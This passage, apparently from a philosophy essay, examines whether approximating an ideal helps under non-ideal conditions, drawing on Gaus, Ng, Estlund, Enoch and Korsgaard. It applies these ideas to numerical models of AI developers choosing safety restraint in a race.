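The political philosopher Gerald Gaus gave the best-known argument that the way to an ideal may lead through worse states. In *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, he develops the picture of justice as height in a mountain range. If each institution added its value separately, the landscape would have a single peak, and bringing any one institution into line with the ideal would lead uphill. But institutions are "coupled", as Gaus (2018) puts it in *Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems*. The justice of one depends on the others, so the landscape is rugged, with many peaks.

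He concludes that, under the conditions he specifies, a society will almost certainly face what he calls The Choice, between "relatively certain (perhaps large) local improvements in justice" and the pursuit of a less certain ideal. *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) quotes the passage that describes these alternatives.

Likeness to an ideal can correlate highly with value even on a rugged landscape, where some steps towards the ideal lower value. Suppose an ideal has ten features and a country adopts them one at a time. Each of the first seven raises the country's value by 1 point, from 0 to 7. The eighth lowers it to 3 and the ninth to 2, and the tenth, which makes all the others work together, raises it to 10. Across these eleven stages, the correlation between the number of features and the value is 0.69, almost exactly what Oba assumed. But if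 the country cannot adopt the tenth feature, the closest it can get to the ideal is worth 2, while stopping at seven features is worth 7. Excluding the ideal also lowers the correlation to 0.56 across the ten stages the country can reach.

Oba advises suspending approximation when a serious failure is likely, and a country that saw the drop coming could stop at seven features. But Gaus thinks we understand societies close to our own much better than distant ones, so a country that has adopted two features may have no idea what the eighth will do.

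The landscape is a problem for Oba's opponents too. A government that accepted only immediate improvements would stop at 7 even if it could reach 10. Not every reform involves The Choice, since the first seven in the example both improve the country and bring it closer to the ideal.

In a comment on Gaus's book, Wiens (2017) warns that a metaphor can hide important parts of a subject if it comes to define the subject instead of helping us explore it. The landscape metaphor makes it easy to forget that somebody has to determine the heights using a standard of justice.

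### Robust policies and case-by-case comparison

Goodin himself suggests the *robustness strategy* of choosing policies that will still serve us well if the range of feasible options changes. He recommends it where policies are hard to change and what is feasible changes quickly. Suppose the third-best and fourth-best options are available now, but only the fourth-best would let us switch to the second-best later. The fourth-best may then be the wiser choice, unless it is much worse than the third-best or the second-best is unlikely ever to become feasible.

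Goodin illustrates the strategy with a case where vaccinating everyone would be best but there isn't enough vaccine. People live in several fairly isolated communities, and only a few travel between them. One plan uses the whole supply on these travellers and protects every community if it succeeds. Another vaccinates enough people in some communities to stop the disease from spreading there, and leaves the other communities unprotected. The first plan looks better, but it could fail if new transport links brought many more travellers. Since a dose can't be reused once it has been given, Goodin thinks the second plan might be wiser.

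Oba replies that robustness is just approximation with a longer time frame, because we choose the fourth-best option to get closer to the ideal later. That fits Goodin's abstract description but not the vaccine example. The second plan's advantage is that it would still work if the situation got worse, not that it leads towards vaccinating everyone. Both plans use up the supply, so the second is no closer to the ideal in the number of people vaccinated either.

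Oba gives a similar reply to Estlund, who suggests that we can sometimes make up for a missing part of an ideal by departing from it further. For example, limits on campaign spending restrict speech, but they may restore some of the political equality that is lost when only the rich can afford to be heard. Oba thinks such a policy is more simply seen as approximating a slightly different ideal of fair political influence. Perhaps it is, but if we can redescribe every successful departure from an ideal as an approximation of another, then approximation can never fail, and the advice to approximate rules nothing out.

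Oba reads Sen, Goodin and Wiens as offering a simpler alternative, which is to compare the available options on the evidence each time. He objects that a government might then introduce a basic income one year and abolish it the next, that it might get stuck on a minor peak, and that it would have to assess every option from scratch. Gaus's landscape supports the worry about minor peaks. The other two objections seem weaker, because a sensible comparison would include the drawbacks of reversing a policy, and a legislature considering three bills can compare just those three.

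Reformers who follow Oba's strategy have to make many of the same comparisons, because they must notice when approximation is likely to do badly. He disagrees with the critics mainly about what to do when there is little evidence either way.

### Barrett's verdict on targets

Barrett thinks we should rarely give an ideal much weight as a target. To aim at one, we need to know which institutions would realise it. People who agree on Rawls's principles may still disagree about whether the principles require free markets, a welfare state or socialism. We also need to know which of these institutions are achievable and which reforms would lead to them. Barrett is pessimistic about our ability to know any of this, partly because even the most talented forecasters do little better than chance on social questions more than five to ten years ahead.

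The ideal may also change along the way, as people learn more about justice or as technology changes. Oba's reformers would update their picture of it as they went. Barrett doesn't think this solves the problem, because the steps they had already taken might have led away from the new ideal.

On this view, the ideal can be at most one target among many, with a small weight that matters when other considerations are nearly tied. Barrett would rather make societies better at improving, by trying different institutions, learning from the results and keeping options open. In Oba's example, some American states could put workers on company boards under laws that expire after ten years, while others do not. The country would then be less like Germany than if Congress had passed a permanent national law, but it would learn more about whether to continue.

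This verdict weakens Oba's general strategy more than his example. Americans can be fairly sure that co-determination is achievable somewhere and can watch how it changes, but they can do neither with a perfectly just society.

### Ng's third best

Some economists also recommend keeping to the ideal when information is poor, but for a different reason. In *Towards a Theory of Third-Best* (2017, first published in 1977), Ng considers a government that faces a distortion it can't remove and doesn't know which way to adjust its other policies. He calls this condition *informational poverty* and argues that the government should follow the ideal rule.

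Suppose the ideal tax on some good is 0, but a distortion elsewhere has moved the best tax to either +1 or −1, with equal chance. The loss from setting the wrong tax is the square of its distance from the best one. Staying at 0 gives a certain loss of 1. Moving to +1 gives no loss if the guess is right and a loss of 4 if it is wrong, which is 2 on average. A tax of t has an average loss of t² + 1, which is smallest when t is 0. So although the government knows that 0 is no longer the best tax, it does better on average by staying there than by guessing.

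The argument assumes that the government knows nothing about the direction, but it doesn't assume any correlation between likeness and value. If the chance that the best tax is +1 rises to 60 per cent, the average loss becomes t² + 1 − 0.4t, and the government should set the tax at 0.2. Often a little knowledge will settle the direction, as in Lipsey and Lancaster's example of two imports, where the direction depends on whether people use the goods together.

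The loss also has to grow faster than the error. Lipsey objects in *Generality Versus Context Specificity* that this cannot be true of very large errors. Once a tax on peanuts is high enough to stop people from buying any, raising it further does no more harm. If the loss in the example could never exceed 1.5, moving to +1 would lose 0.75 on average, and guessing would be better than staying at 0. According to Lipsey, the economist Woo has replied that Ng's rule still holds for departures that are not drastic.

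Lipsey's more important objection is that Ng begins with an economy that follows the ideal rules everywhere and then adds one distortion, while actual governments start with distortions in many markets. Suppose a tax is now at 3, the best tax is equally likely to be 2 or 4, and the loss is the square of the distance from the best tax. Keeping the tax at 3 loses 1. Moving it to the ideal rule of 0 loses either 4 or 16, which is 10 on average. Lipsey concludes that Ng's reasoning supports leaving policy as it is, whether or not that policy follows the ideal rule.

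This conclusion also assumes that the best tax is as likely to be above the present one as below it. If the present tax were 3 and the government still thought the best tax was +1 or −1, it should cut the tax to 0. Being unsure which way to move from 0 is a different belief from being unsure which way to move from 3, and a government can't tell which to hold just from knowing very little.

Ng and Lipsey record a further disagreement in a joint introduction to their debate. Lipsey holds that Ng's rule, if correct, would overturn the main result of the theory of second best, that meeting one more ideal condition may either help or do harm. But Ng's rule is about which policy is best on average, and that policy can still do harm in a particular case.

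Both economists' arguments apply only to choices that can go wrong in either direction, such as a tax or the number of board seats reserved for workers, which can be too high or too low. If company A has already decided to test its AI models, and has no idea whether it should wait more or less than six months while B and C carry on, Ng's argument supports waiting six months. But it gives A no reason to start testing, because a company that does no testing can't do less.

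## Estlund's two surgeons and doing one's part alone

The government in Ng's example may not know which tax is best, but it can set the tax. Ideals of justice are harder to act on because they describe what many people do, and each person controls only their own part.

Estlund imagines a small case of this kind in *Utopophobia*. A patient will die unless one surgeon, Slice, cuts him open and another, Patch, stitches him up. His death will be painless if neither operates, but agonising if Slice cuts and nobody stitches. Slice and Patch both go golfing, and each would have gone even if the other had stayed to operate.

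To put rough numbers on this, let the painless death count as 0, saving the patient as 10 and the agonising death as −5.

| | Patch stitches | Patch plays golf |
|---|---|---|
| Slice cuts | 10 | −5 |
| Slice plays golf | 0 | 0 |

Patch would do no good by turning up alone, since there would be no wound to close. Slice would do harm by turning up alone, even though cutting is half of what the patient needs. The inference that half an operation must be better than none relies on Superset, the principle that the pill example refuted.

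The table also shows why each surgeon can blame the other. When both play golf, neither can improve the result by changing only her own plans, and the same is true when both operate. Game theorists would therefore call both the bad outcome and the good one equilibria. Slice can truthfully say that cutting would have been cruel because Patch was not going to stitch, and Patch can truthfully say that Slice left her nothing to stitch.

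Estlund stipulates that each surgeon would have gone golfing whatever the other did. If Patch would instead have come in on hearing that Slice was at the hospital, Slice could have saved the patient by going there, and she would plainly be to blame for staying away. The stipulation also makes the surgeons' excuses look shabby, since neither stays away because the other does. But a shabby motive doesn't make the right act wrong. A devoted Slice who had begged Patch to come, and failed, would also have been right not to cut.

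### A wrong that nobody commits

Many people feel that the surgeons have wronged the patient. Estlund points out that this is hard to reconcile with what we say about each of them separately, because three claims cannot all be true:

1. Leaving the patient to die is morally wrong.
2. If something is morally wrong, some agent had an obligation to act differently.
3. No agent in this case had an obligation to act differently.

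Someone could give up the first claim and treat the death as a misfortune, as we would if a snowstorm had kept both surgeons at home. Or they could give up the third by finding a duty that one of the surgeons broke, perhaps a duty to be ready to operate. Estlund doubts that any attempt to pin the obligation on an agent will succeed, so he gives up the second claim. On his view, some moral requirements do not fall on any agent. He calls them *plural requirements*. To say that it is a plural requirement that Slice cuts and Patch stitches is to say that:

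- if Slice cuts, Patch has an obligation to stitch;
- if Patch stitches, Slice has an obligation to cut; and
- it ought to be the case that Slice cuts and Patch stitches.

Surgeons who stay on the golf course never trigger the obligations in the first two conditions, so any complaint on the patient's behalf has to come from the third. Estlund says that the "ought" in that condition is neither an obligation on an agent nor another plural requirement, but he doesn't define it in his precis of the book. Without a definition, it is hard to tell how a plural requirement differs from the fact that it would be better if the patient lived.

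"Slice and Patch ought to save the patient" can be true even though "Slice ought to cut" is false. Estlund uses this idea of a plural requirement because social justice may have the same structure. What each citizen ought to do may depend on what the others will do, and a whole society may not be an agent that can have obligations of its own. A plural requirement lets him say that an unjust society falls short of what justice requires, without implying that any of its members ought to carry out their part of the ideal alone.

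The political philosopher Zofia Stemplowska denies that the surgeons could have saved the patient. She compares them to two strangers in separate rooms, each with a thousand numbered buttons, who can save someone's life only by pressing the same number. Neither can find out what the other will press, so it would be odd to say that they ought to have saved that person. Estlund replies that neither stranger knows which button to press, whereas each surgeon knows exactly what the operation needs from her and how to do it. He compares a surgeon to a musician who has all the knowledge and skill she needs to play her half of a duet, but whose partner will not turn up.

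He also imagines both surgeons turning up on the off chance that the other will, though each strongly expects the other to stay away. They would save the patient, but he thinks each would be blameworthy. Given the numbers in the table, he seems right about Slice. Cutting is worth the risk only if the chance that Patch will stitch is better than one in three, and Slice presumably thinks the chance is lower. It is harder to see what Patch would have done wrong, since she can't hurt the patient by coming to stitch. If she thought there was any chance Slice would come, she arguably ought to have come too.

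### Other people's failures as facts

Estlund defends demanding ideals by arguing that people may be able to do what they won't do, and that "I'm not going to" is no defence against a moral requirement. In *Against Utopianism* (2018), written before *Utopophobia* appeared, Enoch accepts this answer when the person who ought to act is also the person who won't. But he objects that political philosophy is about many agents, and that one agent's predictable failure can change what another ought to do.

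His example gives Professor Procrastinate an assistant, who decides whether to accept requests for the professor to referee papers. The professor's lateness does not excuse the professor, but it gives the assistant a good reason to decline. The assistant is allowing for someone else's failing, and in this respect Slice is more like the assistant than the professor, because she has to allow for Patch's.

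Enoch generalises this into a principle he calls *Merely Circumstances*. When I decide how to treat someone, I should take the expected behaviour of third parties into account like any other fact, and whether they would be acting wrongly makes no difference in itself. Slice should therefore respond to Patch's absence as she would if the hospital had run out of thread.

Enoch supports the principle with the example of a drowning child. A decent swimmer standing by the pool should jump in, but perhaps not if a lifeguard is on duty. If the swimmer knows that the lifeguard won't move, he has to jump in. It would be bizarre for him to ask first whether the lifeguard was breaking a rule or had a good excuse, because all that matters is that nobody else will save the child.

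The principle covers only wrongdoing by third parties, people who aren't involved in how I treat someone. What I may do to an attacker in self-defence may well depend on whether the attack is wrong, and Enoch leaves such cases open. He also accepts that wrongdoing can matter indirectly. For instance, if swimmers always stepped in, lifeguards might stop bothering to do their job.

In a 2000 book on moral demands, Liam Murphy defends a view that conflicts with the principle. He thinks nobody has to give more to famine relief than they would have to if everyone gave their share, because it is unfair for other people's shirking to increase one's burden. Enoch replies that this is a complaint between the people who ought to give. The hungry person also has a claim on me as an individual, and that claim seems no weaker because my neighbour is stingy. Enoch's reply is convincing when giving a little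 more would make up the shortfall. When nearly everyone shirks, he still needs some limit on what I must give, but he can base it on what giving costs me, regardless of who is at fault.

Estlund agrees with nearly all of this, including that sensible people take account of what others will do, but he thinks there is more to say about justice. If justice took everyone's failings as given, he argues, a society with widespread, vicious and intractable racism would count as just if its institutions were the right ones for coping with that racism. By the same reasoning, once both surgeons had decided to play golf, nobody could have asked for anything better than leaving the patient alone.

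Enoch and Estlund may disagree more than Estlund allows. Enoch holds that when a principle is not addressed to any agent, everyone's expected behaviour is potentially relevant to it, because there is no one whose refusal we have to disregard. A plural requirement is not addressed to any agent, so Enoch could judge it in light of the surgeons' plans. If we take it as given that both surgeons will play golf, it is unclear how much of the requirement would remain. The dispute makes no difference to Slice, who only has to decide whether to cut, because both philosophers would tell her not to.

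### Two rescuers

The operation does harm if only its first half is done, but some other tasks for two people still do good when only one person acts. Suppose two children are drowning at opposite ends of a lake, with one rescuer near each. Ideally both rescuers swim out. If one walks away, the other can still save the child she can reach, and it would be absurd for her to stay on the shore because the plan called for two rescuers.

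With a saved life again worth 10 points, the value of one person's act in the three cases is as follows.

| Case | If the other person acts | If the other person does not |
|---|---|---|
| Slice, cutting | 10 | −5 |
| One of two rescuers, with two children | 10 | 10 |
| The swimmer by the pool, with one child | 0 | 10 |

The other person's failure takes away Slice's reason to act, leaves the rescuer's unchanged, and gives the swimmer a reason he didn't have before. This bears on the old dispute about whether to give more, less or the same to charity when other people give too little. Enoch reports that Laura Valentini found counterexamples to all three answers and concluded that no general principle was available. He thinks there is one, but that it concerns which facts to consider rather than how much to give.

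### Duties that do not depend on the best outcome

The three cases differ only in which act leads to the best result. Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem is likewise about how to make a value as large as possible. It tells us what someone ought to do only if we add the premise that they ought to bring about the best available outcome. That premise is harmless in Slice's case, where the outcome that matters is the patient's, but in other cases it is the point in dispute.

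Suppose a man has promised to repay a friend £100 by Friday, and everyone else who owes her money has defaulted. He still has to pay. He doesn't first have to work out whether repaying her would bring the world closer to one where people keep their promises, or whether the money would do more good elsewhere. Similarly, a driver may not race through a village just because all the other drivers do. A duty of this sort rules out an option, however highly it would otherwise rank. Someone who accepts the duty can still use the theory of second best to choose among the remaining options.

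This works only for duties that hold whatever others do, and many duties are conditional. If Patch has promised to stitch provided that Slice cuts, her promise lapses when Slice goes golfing. If Slice has promised the patient that she will cut, the patient would surely release her once he learned that nobody would stitch.

Even a strict prohibition on exposing people to grave danger can apply differently depending on what others do. A factory that pours solvent into a clean river endangers the town downstream. If other factories have already ruined the river and the town gets its water elsewhere, the same act may endanger nobody. So even an owner who regards the prohibition as absolute needs to know what the other factories are doing to tell whether it covers his case.

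### The murderer at the door

Immanuel Kant gave the most notorious example of a duty that holds whatever others do. A murderer comes to the door and asks whether his intended victim is in the house. Kant says the householder must not lie, and that a liar is answerable for whatever follows. Suppose the householder says the victim is out, and the victim has slipped out without the householder knowing and runs into the murderer in the street. Kant holds that the householder may then be accused of causing the death.

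Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, argues that Kant's strictness comes from an attractive ideal rather than a love of rules. Treating people as rational beings means letting them decide for themselves whether to contribute to my plans. Nobody can agree to be deceived by a false promise, because anyone who sees through it is no longer accepting a promise. If I lend you money knowing that you won't repay it, I am giving you a present. A lie therefore uses another person's reason as a tool, whether the results are good or bad.

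A second attraction is that each person's responsibility has limits. If I tell you the truth and you use it to do harm, the harm is your doing. Without such a limit, I would have to do whatever produced the best result, given how everyone else was going to behave. Korsgaard takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams the worry that other people's conduct could then make any act my duty, however mean or savage. Someone who accepts limits can refuse to do certain things, even when refusing leads to a worse outcome.

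This is a strong case, but the example of the murderer at the door raises an objection to it. Korsgaard admits that it seems "grotesque" for the householder to say that he has done his part by telling the truth and that the death is not his responsibility. The objection is stronger when keeping a duty makes everyone worse off, including the people it is supposed to protect. If Slice cut alone because she had promised the patient she would, even though the patient was begging her to break the promise, it is hard to see for whose sake she would be keeping it.

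Common sense suggests that a duty no longer binds us when keeping it would have very bad consequences. Korsgaard thinks this is unhelpful because it leaves open how bad the consequences must be and why slightly bad ones shouldn't be enough. She proposes a two-level theory instead.

### An ideal to live up to and a goal to work towards

The two levels come from two of Kant's tests. His *Formula of Humanity* forbids treating a person merely as a means, and on Korsgaard's reading it rules out every lie. His *Formula of Universal Law* allows us to act only on a principle that we could will everyone to follow, and she argues that it permits the lie to the murderer. The murderer has to hide his purpose, so he supposes that the householder doesn't know he is a murderer. Even if everyone lied to murderers, he would therefore still expect a truthful answer, and the lie would work.

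Korsgaard uses the stricter test as the standard for everyday life. When living up to it would make someone "a tool of evil", it becomes a goal to work towards, and the person may depart from it. The weaker test applies even in the worst circumstances. She follows Rawls, whose principles for a society with full compliance become long-term goals where conditions are too bad to realise them. She also cites Kant's laws of war, which let a nation defend itself but require it to fight with a view to eventual peace.

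On Korsgaard's view, other people's misconduct doesn't excuse everything, because the weaker test, the Formula of Universal Law, still applies. Suppose someone's neighbours raise money by making promises they don't intend to keep. The test forbids him to do the same, because false promises raise money only as long as most people are honest. But *Kantian Maxims and Lying* argues that the Formula of Universal Law also forbids lying. If that is right, the lower level of her theory would rule out the lie she introduced it to permit.

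Korsgaard's theory also makes some use of approximation. She writes that we can use an ideal to judge which of the remaining options is least bad, or closest to ideal conduct. The householder could lie, as Samuel Johnson said he would, or he could follow Cardinal Newman's advice to knock the man down and call the police. She thinks Kant's ideal favours Newman, because Kant considered lying worse in itself than force. But she notes that force can also injure people, which is a separate wrong, so she thinks a lie will often be the better choice, even though it is further from the ideal of never deceiving anyone.

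Korsgaard's exception is narrower than the claim that duties yield whenever keeping them makes everyone worse off. Suppose a fisherman keeps to an agreed quota while all the others overfish, and his restraint delays the collapse of the stock by a week. If only outcomes count, he should probably catch what he can, unless the extra week is worth more than his lost income. The answer is less definite under Korsgaard's theory. If the others signed the agreement meaning to break it, they deceived him and are using his honesty for their own profit, much as the murderer hoped to use the householder's. If they signed in good faith and later gave in to temptation, they have let him down, but it is less clear that they have used him.

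## One AI developer and one rival, worked through with numbers

A promise or a strict prohibition might require company A to hold back regardless of the consequences. Apart from such duties, the main question for A is whether holding back makes a catastrophe less likely when its rivals carry on. An invented example with two companies shows which facts decide this.

### What kind of obstacle a rival is

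Suppose that company C has dropped out and that B will not test its models however long A tests its own. This is a level constraint, because B's months of testing stay at zero. On Wiens's analysis, the theorem's own warning therefore does not apply. When A balances two things under its own control, such as the length of its tests and its spending on security, it can use the same rule as in the ideal. (If B always tested for half as long as A, that would force a ratio on the two companies, and the warning could apply.)

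A cannot work out from this rule how long to test, or whether to test at all, because that depends on what A's testing is worth without B's. As with the pills, A's testing could do harm by itself, but only if it interacts strongly with B's.

A critic of A's restraint therefore has to explain how it could do damage. The obvious explanation is that it lets B finish first.

### The first developer to finish

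Suppose that A and B are each trying to build a system so powerful that the first one finished settles what happens to everybody. If A finishes first without restraint, the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent, and with ideal restraint it is 2 per cent. B's system carries a risk of 15 per cent. Without restraint, A has a 70 per cent chance of finishing first, so the total risk is

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 15% = 11.5%

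Restraint makes A's system five times safer but slows A down. The total depends on how much ground A loses.

| A's policy | Risk if A finishes first | Chance that A finishes first | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 10% | 70% | 11.5% |
| Ideal restraint, some ground lost | 2% | 40% | 9.8% |
| Ideal restraint, much ground lost | 2% | 20% | 12.4% |
| Partial restraint | 5% | 60% | 9.0% |

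A's restraint helps if its chance of finishing first falls to 40 per cent, but does harm if that chance falls to 20 per cent, because a less careful company then usually wins instead. Economists worry about a similar problem, carbon leakage, in which one country taxes emissions and its factories move to a country with dirtier power stations.

Partial restraint does better than either extreme. It halves the risk from A's system and lowers A's chance of winning by only 10 points. Ideal restraint removes another 3 points of risk from A's system but lowers A's chance of winning by at least 20 more points. So even where ideal restraint is better than none, A can do better by restraining itself less than the ideal requires.

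We can also check whether A's restraint is like the heart pill, which may harm a patient who takes it alone. Suppose B's risk would be 3 per cent if it showed restraint. A would again finish first 70 per cent of the time if both companies were restrained, and 90 per cent of the time if only B were.

| | B restrained | B unrestrained, A loses some ground | B unrestrained, A loses much ground |
|---|---|---|---|
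| A unrestrained | 9.3% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| A restrained | 2.3% | 9.8% | 12.4% |

A's restraint removes 7 points of risk when B is restrained too. When B is not, A's restraint removes 1.7 points or adds 0.9, depending on how much ground A loses. In these two cases, the interaction is 5.3 and 7.9 points respectively. Restraint by A alone does harm only when the interaction exceeds 7 points, so the critic is right only about the second case.

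### The break-even test

Let a be the risk from A's system without restraint, r the risk from it with restraint, and b the risk from B's system. A finishes first with probability p if it carries on and q if it holds back. The total risk is then

b − p(b − a) if A carries on, and b − q(b − r) if A holds back.

Both expressions start from the risk if B were certain to win and subtract what A's participation is worth, which is A's chance of winning times how much safer its system is than B's. Restraint lowers the total risk when

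q(b − r) > p(b − a)

In the example, the left side is 13q and the right side is 0.7 × 5, or 3.5 points. A should hold back if doing so leaves it more than a 27 per cent chance of finishing first.

If B's system is no riskier than A's would be without restraint, A's restraint cannot raise the total risk. When the two risks are equal, the right side is zero, because A does no good by beating B with an equally dangerous system. Any chance that A wins with a safer system then lowers the total risk. The argument that A must race so that the careful company wins works only if A would still be more careful than B while racing.

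A needs a good estimate of b but is not well placed to make one. If restraint cuts A's chance of winning to 20 per cent, holding back is right only when B's risk is below 13.2 per cent. A company that has seen its own safety work and only heard rumours about its rival's could easily misjudge that risk by a few points, and it profits from overestimating it. B may also believe that it is the more careful developer, in which case both will race even though at least one of them is wrong.

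### How the rival reacts

So far B has done the same thing whatever A does. Suppose instead that A's restraint might lead B to follow, which would cut B's risk from 15 to 3 per cent. This response is *matching*. If m is the chance that B matches, the total in the bad case, where A's chance of winning falls to 20 per cent, becomes

0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × (15% − 12% × m) = 12.4% − 9.6% × m

This is below 11.5 per cent, the total if A carries on, once m exceeds about 9.4 per cent. So a one-in-ten chance that B will follow is enough to reverse the verdict. (The calculation leaves A's chance of winning at 20 per cent even if B matches. B's own restraint would probably slow it down, so the true threshold is a little lower.)

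The chance that B matches A's restraint could also justify ideal restraint over partial restraint. Suppose ideal restraint leaves A a 40 per cent chance of winning, and B would never match partial restraint. Ideal restraint is then the better policy if the chance that B matches it is above about 11 per cent.

The calculation doesn't require B to change its mind about safety. A 9.4 per cent chance of a 12-point cut is an average cut of 1.1 points, and any other cause that reduced B's risk by that much would give the same result. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes one. Faster development leaves less time for safety research on systems at each level of capability, so the risks a and b partly result from the race. If A's restraint slows the whole field, B might build a safer system than it would have in a hurry. A could also publish its safety methods, and B might use them even if it refused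 to wait.

B's reaction can also go the other way. If A holds back and keeps a 40 per cent chance of winning, the total risk falls from 11.5 to 9.8 per cent. But if B sees a better chance of winning and cuts corners until its own risk reaches about 18 per cent, the gain disappears.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers a little evidence about which reaction to expect. Participants chose between Safe and Unsafe development while racing an opponent. Their choices depended on what the opponent had done before, and those who were behind chose Unsafe more often. This is partly encouraging for company A, because its restraint sets an example and improves B's position, both of which should make B more willing to be careful. But A falls behind in the process, and will then be more tempted to give up its restraint before B responds. A chance of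 9.4 per cent is low enough that the result seems relevant, though how volunteers play a game is weak evidence about a company with investors and a board.

### Restraint beyond the ideal share

In the race, other people's failure to hold back gave A a possible reason to do less than its ideal part. It can also be a reason to do more. Suppose the danger comes from how much the two companies do between them, and not from who finishes first. Let T be their total amount of large-scale training in a year, with a value of

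12T − T²

Each unit brings a benefit of 12, but the total harm equals the square of the total number of units, perhaps because the same few outside testers have to check everything. The best total is 6 units, which gives a net benefit of 72 − 36 = 36. If the two companies split that total equally, each gets 3 units.

If B does 5 units, A should do 1, which is more restraint than the ideal requires. If A kept to its ideal share of 3, the total would be 8, worth only 32, and if it copied B, the total would be 10, worth 20. The companies should still follow the ideal rule of adding training until another unit would do no good. Only the amount A should do has changed, as we would expect from Wiens's analysis of level constraints.

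Leakage, by contrast, makes A's restraint less effective but gives A reason to cut further. Suppose B adds half a unit for every unit that A gives up. If A drops from 3 units to 1, B goes up from 5 to 6, and the total is 7. The lowest total A can achieve is 6.5, by stopping training altogether. Leakage would make restraint harmful only if B added more than A gave up, or if B's training were more dangerous than A's, as in the race.

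A may fairly complain that B gets most of the benefit, but by Enoch's reasoning about charity, that complaint is against B and doesn't justify doing less for the people at risk.

Ronzoni (2018), in *On Being Radical for Non-Ideal Reasons*, makes a related point about political aims. When an ideal is out of reach, the best alternative may be further from the status quo than the ideal is, although people usually assume it is closer. She imagines a person whose ideal is social democracy, because it strikes the best balance between equality and the freedom that markets allow. Suppose this balance is unstable, and markets always escape democratic control in the end, with dire results. The person could accept this and add a few humane limits, or could become more anti-capitalist than the ideal requires, giving up some of the benefits of markets to avoid the worst results.

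Ronzoni distinguishes this from the familiar idea that we may have to work harder when others shirk. Her point is about how far the goal is from the status quo, and she offers it only as a possibility. For company A, working harder might mean testing for nine months instead of six. A more radical goal would be to stop building the most capable models, even though all three companies build them carefully in the ideal case.

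### Harms that add up

In the simplest case, A and B do not affect each other. Suppose that both systems come into use and that either could cause a catastrophe, with the same risks as before. If the two risks are independent, A's restraint lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe from 23.5 to 16.7 per cent, a drop of 6.8 points. If B were restrained as well, A's restraint would lower it from 12.7 to 4.9 per cent, a drop of 7.8 points. The small difference between the drops arises only because two catastrophes count the same as one in this measure.

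This is very nearly the separable case, and as Schwarz would expect, A's restraint alone brings the industry closer to the ideal and improves it. To act on this, A needs to know little about B except that A's restraint won't make B's system much more dangerous, for example by sending B customers whom A would have screened out. B's risk would have to rise from 15 to about 22 per cent to cancel the benefit.

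Whether to expect this case or the race depends largely on whether the first powerful system makes the others irrelevant. Economists and AI researchers have built more elaborate models of the competition, and many of their disagreements come from different assumptions on this point.

### Models in which only the winner's safety counts

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) gave an early formal model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, and its AI is safe with probability s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds. Here e is the level of enmity, which ranges from 0, where the teams don't care who wins, to 1, where each team considers a rival's success as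 bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams and both μ and e at 1, each chooses a safety of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If the two teams' enmity falls to one half, both choose full safety and the danger disappears.

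Information makes the race more dangerous in this model. With two teams, and with e and μ both at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if the teams learn their own capabilities, or everybody's. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team can adopt a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. At that level, the second team could win only by building an AI so unsafe that the team would rather lose.

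Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team acts in its own interest. We can also use their payoffs to work out what happens if the leader is more careful than self-interest would make it. Let A lead B by 0.3, let e be one half, and suppose B sees A's choice before making its own. To win, B must set its safety slightly more than 0.3 below A's, and it does so whenever winning at that level of safety is worth more to it than losing.

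| A's safety | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | A | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.7 | B | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.9 | B | 0.6 | 40% |
| 1.0 | B | 0.7 | 30% |

If A takes slightly more care than its lead can support, the outcome is much worse, because A loses to a rival that has cut corners to beat it. If A takes complete care, the outcome is better than if it stops at 0.6, because B can win without hurrying. Partial restraint did best in the earlier example because B's risk stayed at 15 per cent whatever A did, whereas here B is as careful as it can be while still winning. A self-interested A would still stop at 0.6, because winning there is worth 0.6 to it and losing to B at 0.7 is worth only 0.35.

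*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also makes the risk depend on the winner's safety, but its two countries can only observe a moratorium, with a safety of 1, or race, with a safety of 0.85. Capability and luck decide who wins, and racing gives a boost against a rival that pauses. Since both countries are equally dangerous when they race, the break-even test implies that one country's pause cannot raise the total risk. For example, if the countries are equally capable and the boost lets a lone racer win 73 per cent of the time, a lone pause cuts the risk from 15 to about 11 per cent.

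Whether the pause is in the country's own interest depends on W, the share of the prize that the loser misses. With the same numbers, if W is below about 0.21, a country does better to pause whatever the other does. Between 0.21 and 0.47, it should pause only if the other does, just as each of Estlund's surgeons should operate only if the other will. Above 0.47, it should race in either case. The model therefore gives reason for hope only if coming second in a safe race isn't too bad.

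*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the opposite assumption, that the winner takes everything. It concludes that players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be, because everyone bears it regardless of who causes it. Suppose winning is worth 100, losing is worth nothing, and the winner's system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a loss of D to both players. The expected value of winning is then 100 − 0.1D and that of losing is −0.1D, so the difference is 100 regardless of the size of D.

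D cancels only if the rival's system is just as dangerous and just as certain to arrive. If A could win with a 2 per cent risk, or if B might wait too, the probability of D would differ between the two sides of the comparison, and a large enough D would determine which side came out ahead. The result is therefore a poor guide for a company deciding whether to make its own system safer.

### Models in which the danger is shared

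Some recent models drop the assumption that only the winner matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower rate. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm, whichever it is, has moved beyond what is safe, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. A firm therefore cannot increase the danger by slowing down if its rival's speed stays the same.

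Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader would gain from slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does. At intermediate levels, both racing and mutual restraint can persist, and each firm's best policy depends on what it expects the other to do.

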